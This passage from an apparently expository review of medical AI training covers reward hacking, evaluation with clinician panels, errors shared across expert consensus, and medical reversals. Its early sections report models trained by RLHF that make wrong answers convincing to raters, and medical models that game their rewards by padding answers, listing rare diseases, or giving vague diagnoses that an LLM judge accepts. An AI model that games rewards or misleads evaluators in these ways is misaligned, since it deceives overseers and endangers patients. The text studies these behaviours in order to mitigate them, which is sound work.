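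Training for approval may make wrong answers convincing to people, which is more serious than stray brackets, since a clinician would probably notice those. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading questions and programming problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten university students had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters were not clinicians, and the training method was PPO.

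| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests the students ran.

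Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the reading experiment, which they describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the training software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered, and that the reward models never saw the passages at all. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound convincing. With full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy in the general-reward setting rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut off about a third of the problems.

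The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training. They better describe training in which neither the policy nor the reward model has the facts needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Medical training can come close to that when a conversation leaves out the patient's medicines or kidney function.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Wen and colleagues' study with clinicians. The nearest evidence is from Lin and colleagues, whose clinicians found ClinMPO's wrong answers better presented but could see the reference answer. Expertise should help people spot errors, but only if they take the time to look. Wen and colleagues' readers used their full three minutes, while the surgeons who judged CLR-voyance usually decided within 20 seconds.

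### Medical models that gamed their rewards

Adly and colleagues saw several kinds of gaming while training Gazal-R1 with GRPO. One version of their reward gave more credit to shorter correct answers and, to encourage further reasoning, to longer wrong ones. The policy began padding its answers with repeated phrases, so the team added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. Around step 526, soon after the first pass through the training questions, the policy put bold-type markers around almost every word and added meaningless filler, and its reasoning became inconsistent. It later recovered. On one examination, MedMCQA, the final model scored 71.9%, below the SFT version's 72.3%. Adly and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

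*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a model for diagnosing tissue samples that learned two tricks more specific to medicine. It added rare diseases to its list for every case, on the chance that one was right, and it gave diagnoses so vague that the LLM judge accepted them as matches. The team then had the judge check for contradictions, such as a diagnosis impossible for the patient's sex. They also compared each diagnosis with related but wrong ones from the original case report, and treated it as too vague if it matched most of them. If a diagnosis was contradictory or too vague, the policy lost its diagnostic reward and a further 0.3 points.

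A composite reward combines credit for the right answer with terms that discourage known tricks. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained a model on medical multiple-choice questions and penalised it for stating the answer where the reasoning should be and for putting the reasoning outside its assigned section. They used an older algorithm than GRPO and report better formatting and less reward hacking. The first penalty compares the reasoning with phrases such as "the correct answer is", so a policy could avoid it by writing plausible filler.

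Gu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a composite reward for accuracy, structured reasoning and staying on topic. On MedQA, LLM judges counted an average of 0.69 unsupported claims per answer before training, 1.21 after ordinary GRPO and 1.06 with the composite reward. The model trained with the composite reward also made more sound claims. If the judges' counts of sound and unsupported claims can be added, about 10% of claims were unsupported before training, 15% after ordinary GRPO and 10% with the composite reward. The composite reward seems to have prevented most of the increase in the share of unsupported claims, although each answer still contained more of them on average than before training.

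Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, rewarded the reasoning itself. They turned a reference explanation of each case into a network of linked medical facts, then scored how many of those facts and links the policy's reasoning reproduced. Their model and AlphaMed, a model trained with GRPO only on final answers, both scored 75.41% on MedQA. However, when LLM judges assessed the reasoning behind correct answers, AlphaMed scored 0.98 for logical coherence, while MedCEG averaged 8.64 across five qualities. But the *MedCEG* reward only counts the reference facts that appear, so the policy can add false claims without losing points, as it can under a rubric that rewards only what an answer contains.

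### Remedies and their warning signs

Penalties for known tricks can't catch new ones. Developers also have more general remedies, each suited to a different warning sign.

| Remedy | What it limits | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | Answers unlike those the reward model learned from | The policy moves away from the reference model quickly, or its formatting breaks down |
| Early stopping | Training after quality has peaked | An independent score stalls while the reward rises |
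| Length control | Padding and needless claims | Answers grow longer without becoming more accurate |
| Several reward models | Tricks that work on only one of them | Reward models or judges increasingly disagree about the same answers |
| Fresh clinician judgements | Reliance on an outdated reward model | Clinicians no longer agree with the reward model about the policy's new answers |

The evidence for the drift penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it made quality level off sooner but did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like early stopping. They warn that other training settings might change this. Gu and colleagues included a drift penalty and still had unstable training when the policy moved away too quickly. Adly and colleagues removed theirs before the trouble at step 526, but they did not run the same training with the penalty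 for comparison.

Early stopping has stronger support, provided that the signal for stopping comes from outside the reward. In all of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. They propose a signal that is cheaper than scoring answers with a group of leading models. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the software compares how likely the policy is to write them with and without it. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the difference shrinks. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' scores. This signal can't reveal a fault that the rubric omits.

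Length control can remove useful content along with padding. When Adly and colleagues penalised long answers, the average length fell from 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465, and the penalty began to suppress necessary reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods such as DPO, found that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse. A developer should therefore check whether accuracy holds as answers get shorter.

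Using several reward models or judges makes it harder for a policy to exploit one model's peculiarities, but does little about mistakes they share. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges failed in the same ways, so combining them would probably leave many of those failures in place. Yang and colleagues tried a form of variety that takes less compute. At every step, they removed a random part of each rubric, dropping the same criteria for all the answers in a group. Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The best score at any point hardly changed (31.5% against 31.2%), so stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked about as well.

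Fresh human judgements address the cause most directly, because they cover the answers that the policy now writes. The best-known evidence is from outside medicine. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting new comparisons during training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Small checks are practical even with clinicians. If three clinicians each spent two minutes on each of 100 new answers, one check would take ten hours of clinician time, and six checks during a training run would take 60. The checks should include some cases whose correct answer the developer knows from a source outside the panel, since clinicians may also approve a persuasive mistake.

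## Testing the trained model with a clinician panel

Clinicians who check answers during training influence the model, because the developer uses their verdicts to help decide when to stop training and what to penalise. The final test therefore needs different clinicians. If the panel that disliked the extra blood test for the man on warfarin also judged the finished model, it would approve advice that its verdicts had helped train the model to give.

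### Designing the test

The test should use new cases as well as new clinicians. Results are separate evidence only if they come from separate judgements. Lin and colleagues used the same three clinicians' comparisons to check their reward model and to judge the policy trained with it, so any unusual preferences those three had would have affected both results.

The panel should see the answers blinded and in one format, so that style does not reveal which model wrote them. But trimming every answer to the same length may hide a real difference, such as how exhaustive the answers are, which divided the physicians who judged CLR-voyance.

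The developer should also choose the main outcome before seeing any results. If clinicians compare two equally good models on eight independent scales, and each scale has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. The scales should suit the people who use them. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* tests a chatbot on cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease. Nonspecialists judged only whether an answer addressed the question and would help in practice, while cardiologists judged its accuracy, agreement with guidelines, reasoning, completeness and freedom from bias.

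The number of cases needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. If clinicians prefer the trained model 60% of the time, a study needs about 194 comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer it 65% of the time, the study needs about 85. Testing for rare dangerous answers takes many more cases, because a panel that finds none in 100 cases can't rule out a true rate of 3%.

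Finally, clinicians should answer the same questions, and the panel should judge their answers by the same rule. An average score of 4 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent doctor would have scored. In the amyloidosis study, evaluators saw a cardiologist's answer beside the chatbot's, without knowing which was which, and had to choose one.

### The advantage of belonging to the panel

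For yes-or-no questions, a developer might compare how often the model matches the panel's majority with how often each member does. This comparison is unfair to the model because each member's vote helped form the majority.

Suppose three clinicians are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896$$

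A member differs from the majority only when both other members vote against them. Either the member is right and both others are wrong (0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032), or the member is wrong and both others are right (0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128). These probabilities add up to 0.16, so each member matches the majority 84% of the time.

An outsider who is also right 80% of the time has no vote, and matches the majority only when both are right or both are wrong:

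$$0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 = 0.738$$

The outsider is as skilled as the panel members but matches the majority ten percentage points less often. A model would have to be right about 93% of the time to match the majority as often as the members do. Even a model that was always right would match it only 89.6% of the time.

The remedy is to leave out each clinician in turn, then compare both that clinician and the model with the clinicians who remain.

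| Comparison | Panel member | Equally skilled outsider |
|---|---|---|
| With the majority of all three clinicians | 84% | 74% |
| With each of the other two, averaged | 68% | 68% |
| With the other two, on cases where they agree | 76% | 76% |

The two remaining clinicians can disagree, so the last two rows avoid a majority vote. A panel of four is more convenient because three remain to vote. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, uses four annotators in this way. Leaving a clinician out removes the effect of that person's vote, but not of mistakes that all the members share.

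A developer can also make the opposite error by comparing the model's agreement with the majority (74% for the outsider) with the average agreement between pairs of clinicians (68%). This makes the outsider look better than a clinician of equal skill. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds this pattern in real data, where language models generally agreed more closely with the majority of three human coders than with the individual coders.

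In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn the leave-one-out comparison into a formal test. They leave out each annotator in turn and count how often the model matches the others at least as well as that person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does. The model wins against that person if its share of cases is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases.

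Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, but a clinical test needs a much smaller one. With the three clinicians in the example, a model that answered by coin toss would fall short of each clinician by only 0.18, so with enough cases it would pass. A clinical test should also report separate results for different kinds of judgement. When Calderon and colleagues applied their test to images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but did poorly on shape, including asymmetry and irregular borders.

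### The infertility study

Liu and colleagues' infertility study, published in September 2026, used 8,201 patient records from one hospital in Chengdu, China. The model had to make five decisions from each patient's history and test results, and explain its reasoning. The decisions were the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, one of 11 treatment strategies, one of 12 protocols for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone that stimulates them.

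In SFT, an eight-billion-parameter medical model learned to imitate the decisions in the charts, along with reasoning that ChatGPT-4o had written to explain them. GRPO continued from that model with groups of five answers and this reward:

$$r = 0.3\,r_{\text{strategy}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{protocol}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

The first three parts of the reward are for matching the chart. The dose scores 1 if it is within 25 units of the charted dose, 0.5 if within 50, and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the initial diagnosis or the reasoning.

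Liu and colleagues kept 821 cases out of all training and used them for the automatic comparison.

| Measure | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.57% | 92.57% |
| Treatment strategy | 73.81% | 76.49% |
| Stimulation protocol | 63.70% | 62.36% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 77.14% |
| Initial diagnosis, exact match | 16.08% | 20.32% |
| Average error in dose | 43.88 units | 44.94 units |

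GRPO had the best average, but by less than half a percentage point. Its gain on treatment strategy amounts to 22 patients and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.118). Results for protocol and dose, which made up half of the reward, were both slightly worse. The largest gain was in the initial diagnosis, which was not part of the reward and was marked by a language model.

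Two of the authors, both specialists, then reviewed 100 cases blind. They chose the SFT response as best in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO response in 26.2% and the charted plan in 22.6%. They also gave SFT slightly higher average ratings:

| Rating out of 5 | SFT | GRPO | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | 0.07 |
| Feasibility of treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.06 |

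None of these differences is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In the first version of the study, from November 2025, Liu and colleagues reported adjusted P values of 0.048 for reasoning and 0.045 for feasibility, and wrote that clinicians "consistently prefer the SFT model". In the published version, they are more cautious and call the review exploratory.

The specialists' choices of best response gave a clearer result. Excluding verdicts for the charted plan, they favoured SFT over GRPO 66.2% of the time. But one specialist favoured SFT 77.5% of the time and the other only 54%, so nearly nine-tenths of its lead over an even split came from one person. When those verdicts are included, SFT's share is 51.2%, with a published confidence interval of 44.2% to 58.1%. This interval treats the two specialists' verdicts as 200 independent observations, so it is of little use for predicting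 what a third specialist would choose.

The specialists' ratings had a weighted kappa of only 0.05, which also weakens the study's finding that feasibility ratings were unrelated to dose errors. The correlation was −0.11 for SFT and 0.09 for GRPO, and neither differed reliably from zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the specialists judged the plan as a whole rather than any single decision.

The ratings may have been too noisy to reveal a connection between dose error and feasibility. If one specialist's ratings have a reliability of about 0.05, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.095 for the average of two. Even a perfect relation between dose error and true feasibility would then produce a correlation of only about 0.31, the square root of 0.095. A reviewer may also judge a dose feasible even though the patient's doctor chose a different one.

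The specialists flagged hallucinations in 18.5% of their judgements of SFT responses and 15% of those of GRPO responses, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the hallucinations were harmless, such as a breast cyst that the patient did not have. On a second look, the specialists classed ten of the 67 hallucinations as potentially unsafe. Responses rated highly for reasoning and feasibility could therefore still contain invented facts.

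### The alignment paradox

Liu and colleagues describe their result as a possible "alignment paradox", in which training improves a model's automatic scores but lowers clinicians' opinion of its reasoning and treatment plans. Their evidence is the ratings, the choice of best response, and uneven changes across types of treatment. The first two come from the same two people, so they are not independent.

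The third concerns only automatic scores. GRPO did better on standard in vitro fertilisation but worse on intracytoplasmic sperm injection, in which a laboratory injects a single sperm into each egg. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because sperm test results appeared only in free-text notes. The uneven gain is a good reason to examine subgroups, but it does not show that clinicians disliked what the automatic tests rewarded.

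The automatic tests and the review also measured agreement with different clinicians. GRPO rewarded the model for matching the decisions of the doctors who treated the patients, but the two reviewers chose those doctors' plans least often. A model could therefore agree more with the charts and less with the reviewers. The study did not track whether the plans led to pregnancies or complications, so neither group's judgement can establish which plan was right.

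But that cannot explain much of the preference for SFT, since the two models matched the charts almost equally often. Changes in the reasoning are a more likely cause. The reward depended only on the final decisions, and the drift penalty had a weight of only 0.001, one-fortieth of the value Shao and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues also think that such a reward did nothing to preserve good reasoning.

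*MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions from retrieved evidence, supports that explanation. Rewarding only the outcome raised accuracy by 9.5 points over supervised fine-tuning but hardly changed safety (0.8 points, P = 0.68). The model's claims also became less faithful to the evidence. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised safety by 13.2 points compared with rewarding the outcome alone.

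Clinicians do not generally prefer SFT to GRPO. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026), two radiologists compared explanations for 50 radiology reports in shuffled order. One preferred the GRPO model in 30 cases and the SFT model in 17, and the other preferred GRPO in 18 and SFT in 11. Neither result is conclusive alone, but both favour GRPO. The SFT model in that study often gave just a list of diseases, and GRPO partly restored its reasoning. In the infertility study, SFT had taught the model to write detailed reasoning, so GRPO had more room to make it worse.

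*ResidencyRL* (2026) reports a larger gain from reinforcement learning in simulated clinical encounters. In a blinded comparison on 97 cases, clinicians preferred the trained model's management plan 75.3% of the time, and its communication did not get worse. These results make a general conflict between reinforcement learning and clinicians' preferences unlikely. A developer could test for such a conflict within a single project by asking a larger panel to compare several versions saved during training and checking whether the panel's preference for them falls as the reward rises.

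### Three clinicians and a GRPO baseline

Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, compared their own method with a GRPO baseline. Their method follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a claim needs evidence, a reason connecting the two, general support for that reason, a statement of certainty and a reply to rival claims. Their model learns to write such diagnostic arguments by imitation, in three stages. The GRPO baseline received a reward of 1 for a correct final diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and a small penalty for unreadable output.

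An LLM judge scored the reasoning on 897 test cases, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two methods' scores differed by at most 0.35 points on each of four base models. Three clinicians then scored 50 randomly chosen cases with the same criteria, without knowing which method had produced each answer.

| Method | Clinicians' score for reasoning | Clinicians' score for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 51.5 | 46.7 |
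| SFT on the dataset's own explanations | 54.5 | 48.3 |
| GRPO | 61.0 | 51.7 |
| Imitation in three stages | 71.0 | 53.3 |

The clinicians' scores for the two best methods differed by ten points, or 0.4 points on the original five-point scale, while the judge's scores for them were almost the same. Zhan and colleagues say that the clinicians' ranking mirrors the judge's, but it does not for these two methods. The judge's scores correlated well with the clinicians' overall (0.74), so a judge's scores can separate strong answers from weak ones and still miss a difference between two good methods.

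The clinicians agreed moderately well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.63. That figure is the reliability of the three clinicians' average rating. A single clinician's reliability would be about 0.36 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

The study does not test the alignment paradox a second time, because the clinicians did not score the model that GRPO started from. That model had learned the same kind of argument by imitation in a single stage. The LLM judge scored its reasoning 2.3 to 2.7 points higher after GRPO, but the judge failed to separate the two best methods, so this is weak evidence of what clinicians would have thought. Including the starting model in the clinicians' 50 cases would have required only 50 more answers from each clinician.

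### Agreement with the St. Gallen panel

A much larger panel votes at the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference, where specialists recommend treatments when the evidence is ambiguous or conflicting. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) gave four general-purpose models 81 multiple-choice questions from the 2025 conference. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question. The conference had not yet published the votes, so none of the models had trained on them. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, chose the panel's most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time.

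*St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* reported similar figures, 60% to 64%, for three other models. Those models also gave fairly consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Oseledchyk and colleagues asked each question only once, so the small differences between their models are not enough to rank them.

The number of options affects these percentages, because a model that guesses will match the panel on half of all two-option questions.

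| Options in the question | Agreement with the panel | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 or more | 42.6% | 18.8% |
| All questions | 58.6% | 29.8% |

The models' lead over guessing was smallest on two-option questions, where it could have been due to chance. There were only 15 of these, so the estimate is imprecise.

Oseledchyk and colleagues also measured how strongly the panel agreed on each question. If a share $P_{\max}$ of the experts chose the most popular of $k$ options, the strength of consensus is

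$$100 \times \frac{P_{\max} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

A consensus score of 0 means the votes were evenly spread, and 100 means they were unanimous. The formula corrects for the number of options, as kappa corrects for chance. With each ten-point rise in consensus, the odds that a model would match the panel grew by a factor of about 1.5. The models matched the most popular answer less than half the time when consensus was weak, but 75% to 100% of the time when the panel was nearly unanimous.

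Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that the models mainly amplify prevailing evidence and have significant limitations where it is ambiguous, but individual experts would show the same pattern if scored by the same rule. On a four-option question with a consensus strength of 20, only 40% of the experts chose the most popular answer, so an expert picked at random would match it 40% of the time. A fair test would compare how often each model matches the most popular answer with the average share of experts who chose it. With more than 60 voters, an expert's own vote hardly affects the result, so it need not be excluded when scoring that expert.

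The models were not always wrong when they disagreed with the panel. On 40 questions, at most two of the four models chose the panel's first choice. A breast cancer specialist reviewed these and found inferior reasoning or missing knowledge in 18, defensible alternatives in 14 and useful insights in eight. In seven of the 18, none of the models mentioned a major trial of a drug relevant to the question. The specialist was a co-author and knew how both the panel and the models had answered, so the categories are only a rough guide.

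### Five physicians and 44 ethics cases

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, tried to make models agree more closely with a panel of five physicians without training the models. The physicians answered yes-or-no questions about 44 invented cases involving patient autonomy, such as whether an ambulance crew should take a man with chest pain to hospital against his wishes. The majority answer was treated as the panel's consensus. Mugu and colleagues then revised the models' prompts until they could not reduce the number of disagreements further.

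| Model | Matches before, out of 44 | Matches after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 | 39 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 38 | 0 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 26 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

Mugu and colleagues tuned and tested the prompts on the same 44 cases, so the final figures do not show how well the revised prompts would work on new cases. Choosing the best of many prompts raises the score even when none is better than the others. If 20 prompts each matched the panel 60% of the time on average, and their results varied independently, the best would match it on about 74% of the 44 cases by chance. The improvements here were larger than that, but the team also changed the wording of individual questions.

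In one case, a nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school, a teacher takes her to hospital, and she needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini answered yes to the original question of whether the surgeon could proceed, but no when the question was revised to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority to proceed". The new wording points to the missing parental consent, the issue the case was meant to test. A doctor using the model would have to notice that problem before they could ask the revised question.

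The models' final kappas are not directly comparable to the physicians' 0.77, although the values look similar. The physicians' figure measures agreement among individuals, while the models' figures measure agreement with the majority, which is usually higher for an equally skilled outsider. A fair test would use new cases in their original wording and, for each physician in turn, compare both that physician and the model with the other four physicians.

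## When a panel's consensus is wrong

Leaving out each clinician in turn makes the comparison between a model and a panel fairer, but the model still scores higher on the test if it repeats a mistake the clinicians share.

### Why a majority can beat its members

The main argument for trusting a panel is that independent errors tend to cancel. If three clinicians are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right 89.6% of the time. Condorcet showed that, for yes-or-no questions, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters err independently.

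Clinicians on a panel are independent only if one clinician's mistake on a case does not make a colleague's mistake more likely. Clinicians who learned from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines often do not meet this condition, even if they never discuss the case.

Suppose that 15% of the cases are misleading, like that of the man on warfarin, and that each clinician has only a 20% chance of getting such a case right. On the other 85%, each clinician is right 90.6% of the time. Average accuracy is still 80%, so a test of individual clinicians would find nothing unusual. Within each type of case, let the clinicians err independently. A majority of three is then right on 10.4% of the misleading cases and 97.5% of the others, which gives

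$$0.15 \times 0.104 + 0.85 \times 0.975 = 0.844$$

| Clinicians on the panel | Majority right, all errors independent | Majority right, 15% of cases misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.3% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 85.3% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 85.0% |

As the panel grows, its accuracy peaks at 85.3% and then falls slightly, because a large panel gets nearly every ordinary case right but nearly every misleading case wrong. On the misleading cases, a single clinician is more accurate than the panel's vote.

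The panel with the shared error has higher agreement but a less accurate majority, so a reader could not detect the error from the agreement figures. Two clinicians with the shared error give the same verdict on 81% of cases, compared with 68% if all errors were independent. If yes and no are each correct half the time, Cohen's kappa is 0.61 for the clinicians with the shared error and 0.36 for the others, which the Landis and Koch scale classes as "substantial" and "fair" agreement.

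Misleading cases also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. If three clinicians make errors independently, only 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. With the misleading cases included, 11% are wrong, and these errors make up about half of the panel's mistakes. A developer who sent only split verdicts for further review would miss that half.

### A test that a perfect model loses

Two models could take a test marked by this panel, one that is never wrong and one that is right exactly as often as a clinician on each type of case. The second model would therefore usually get the misleading cases wrong.

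| Model | Truly right | Matches the majority of three | Matches it when the panel is unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Errs as the clinicians do | 80% | 86.4% | 89.3% |

The worse model scores higher because the panel marks the perfect model down whenever the majority is wrong, but often rewards the worse model for making the majority's mistakes.

Training would make the problem worse. On the misleading questions, a single clinician approves 80% of bad answers and rejects 80% of good ones. The factor $1-a-b$, the share of the correct signal that survives random error, is then −0.6, so GRPO pushes the policy towards the bad answers. A majority vote of three clinicians strengthens this wrong signal, because the factor falls to −0.79.

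These percentages depend on invented numbers, and nobody knows what share of real clinical questions would mislead most clinicians. But medicine has long used panels when there was no known answer, and has later found that accepted practices were wrong.

### Panels as the standard in diagnostic research

Researchers measure a diagnostic test's accuracy against a reference standard, the best available verdict on whether each patient has the disease. Most conditions have no single error-free test, so researchers often ask several experts to diagnose each patient from their history, examination, scans and blood results.

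*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which a panel decided the reference diagnosis. Of these studies, 37% concerned psychiatric disorders, and half of those concerned dementia. Almost half of the panels whose size was known had two members, and none had more than nine. Bertens and colleagues consider panels of three or fewer small, because researchers convene panels when the diagnosis is difficult.

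They also cite earlier evidence that several clinicians interpret tests more accurately than one, but few of the studies compared their own panel's diagnoses with another method. Seventeen reported kappa or percentage agreement, while only ten made such a comparison, and four of those ten used the patients' later course.

Using an expert panel as the reference standard is now common in research on AI. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found 318 studies published between 2012 and 2022 that used one. In 31% of them, the test under evaluation was a software tool. The median panel had three experts, and only 5% of the studies recorded how certain the experts were.

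Some studies dropped the patients the experts disagreed on. Kellerhuis and colleagues advise strongly against this, because it removes the hardest cases and makes the test look more accurate than it is. In the invented example, dropping cases with split verdicts raises the score of the model that errs like a clinician from 86% to 89%, although it is right only 80% of the time.

Making experts answer yes or no causes a different distortion, which Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) examined by simulation in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*. Suppose a panel thinks each of ten patients has a 70% chance of heart failure. If it has to choose, it answers yes for all ten, and about three of those answers are wrong. A perfect test would then appear to miss about three of the ten cases.

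Another danger is incorporation bias, which arises when experts see the result of the test they are helping evaluate. They may give it too much weight, and the test then looks accurate partly because it influenced the standard. Clinicians who judge an AI answer have to read it, so they are always exposed to this bias. Two of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed had the panel diagnose patients first without the test result and then with it. A developer could ask clinicians to write down what they would advise before they see the model's answer. This would show how often a persuasive answer changes their minds, but it would not correct a mistake they already shared.

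### Accepted practices that trials overturned

A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser one. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched 3,017 trials from three leading journals. They found 396 reversals among the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, or about 24%.

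One of the reversals concerned thigh-length compression stockings for patients who have just had a stroke and are at risk of blood clots in the legs. National stroke guidelines recommended the stockings, although few trials had tested them in this group. A trial published in 2009 assigned about 2,500 patients to usual care with or without the stockings.

| Result | With stockings | Without stockings |
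|---|---|---|
| Clots in the deep veins | 126 (10%) | 133 (10.5%) |
| Adverse events | 64 (5%) | 16 (1%) |

The stockings made no clear difference to clots and caused about 38 extra adverse events per 1,000 patients. If a developer had asked a panel of stroke doctors to mark AI answers in 2008, most would probably have marked down an answer that left out the stockings. A guideline would have supported them, and their agreement would have been high.

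The 24% doesn't estimate how often clinicians' consensus is wrong, because researchers tend to run trials of practices that someone already doubts. Nobody runs a trial to check whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes, for example. The rate also varies by field and by method of counting. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established cancer practices, or 13%. Even so, both reviews show that a practice can become standard and enter guidelines without being better than the alternative.

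### Scoring trainees by agreement with experts

Medical schools also use a test marked by a panel, the script concordance test, which measures how well trainees interpret new information when a case is uncertain. "Script" is a psychologist's term for the organised knowledge of an illness that a clinician builds with experience.

*Script Concordance Testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a 58-year-old woman who has had spells of vertigo for two weeks and feels well between them. The question names a possible diagnosis, such as brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain, and then adds a finding, such as a history of high blood pressure. The trainee marks how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no effect.

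No answer is officially correct. Experienced clinicians take the same test separately, and their most popular answer earns full credit. Other answers earn credit in proportion to the number of clinicians who chose them. Suppose 15 clinicians answer one question:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who chose it | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

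The method preserves differences of opinion that a majority vote would discard. But Fournier, Demeester and Charlin acknowledge in *Script Concordance Tests* (2008) that the link between high concordance with the panel and the best use of the information is an inference.

Supporters point out that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9, and fourth-year students outscored third-year students. This is good evidence that the test measures something clinicians acquire in training and practice, but weaker evidence that the panel is right. Experienced clinicians would also score higher if the whole profession shared a mistake that students had not yet learned.

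*Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) raises three objections. First, the scoring key contains logical inconsistencies. In the table, for instance, a trainee earns some credit for saying that the finding makes the diagnosis less likely, although full credit goes to the opposite claim. Second, studies of the tests' reliability have generally ignored differences between panels and between panel members. Third, answers near the middle of the scale earn more credit on average than those at the ends. When Lineberry and colleagues rescored one published test, they found that a candidate who answered 0 to every question would have scored higher than most of the people who took it.

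The last objection relies on a rescored test that had a panel of only eight. On three other tests with panels of at least 15, answering 0 to every question would have scored between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average candidate. That is still at least one standard deviation better than random guessing, so the trick still works, though less well. Test writers can make the trick less effective by including fewer questions to which most of the panel answers 0, but they would then test less often whether trainees recognise irrelevant information, which is a useful clinical skill.

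Who sits on the panel also matters, though not much. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* compares the scores that the same answers from 985 students received under different panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 when residents set the answer key, 67.1 when less experienced physicians set it and 65.4 when experienced physicians did.

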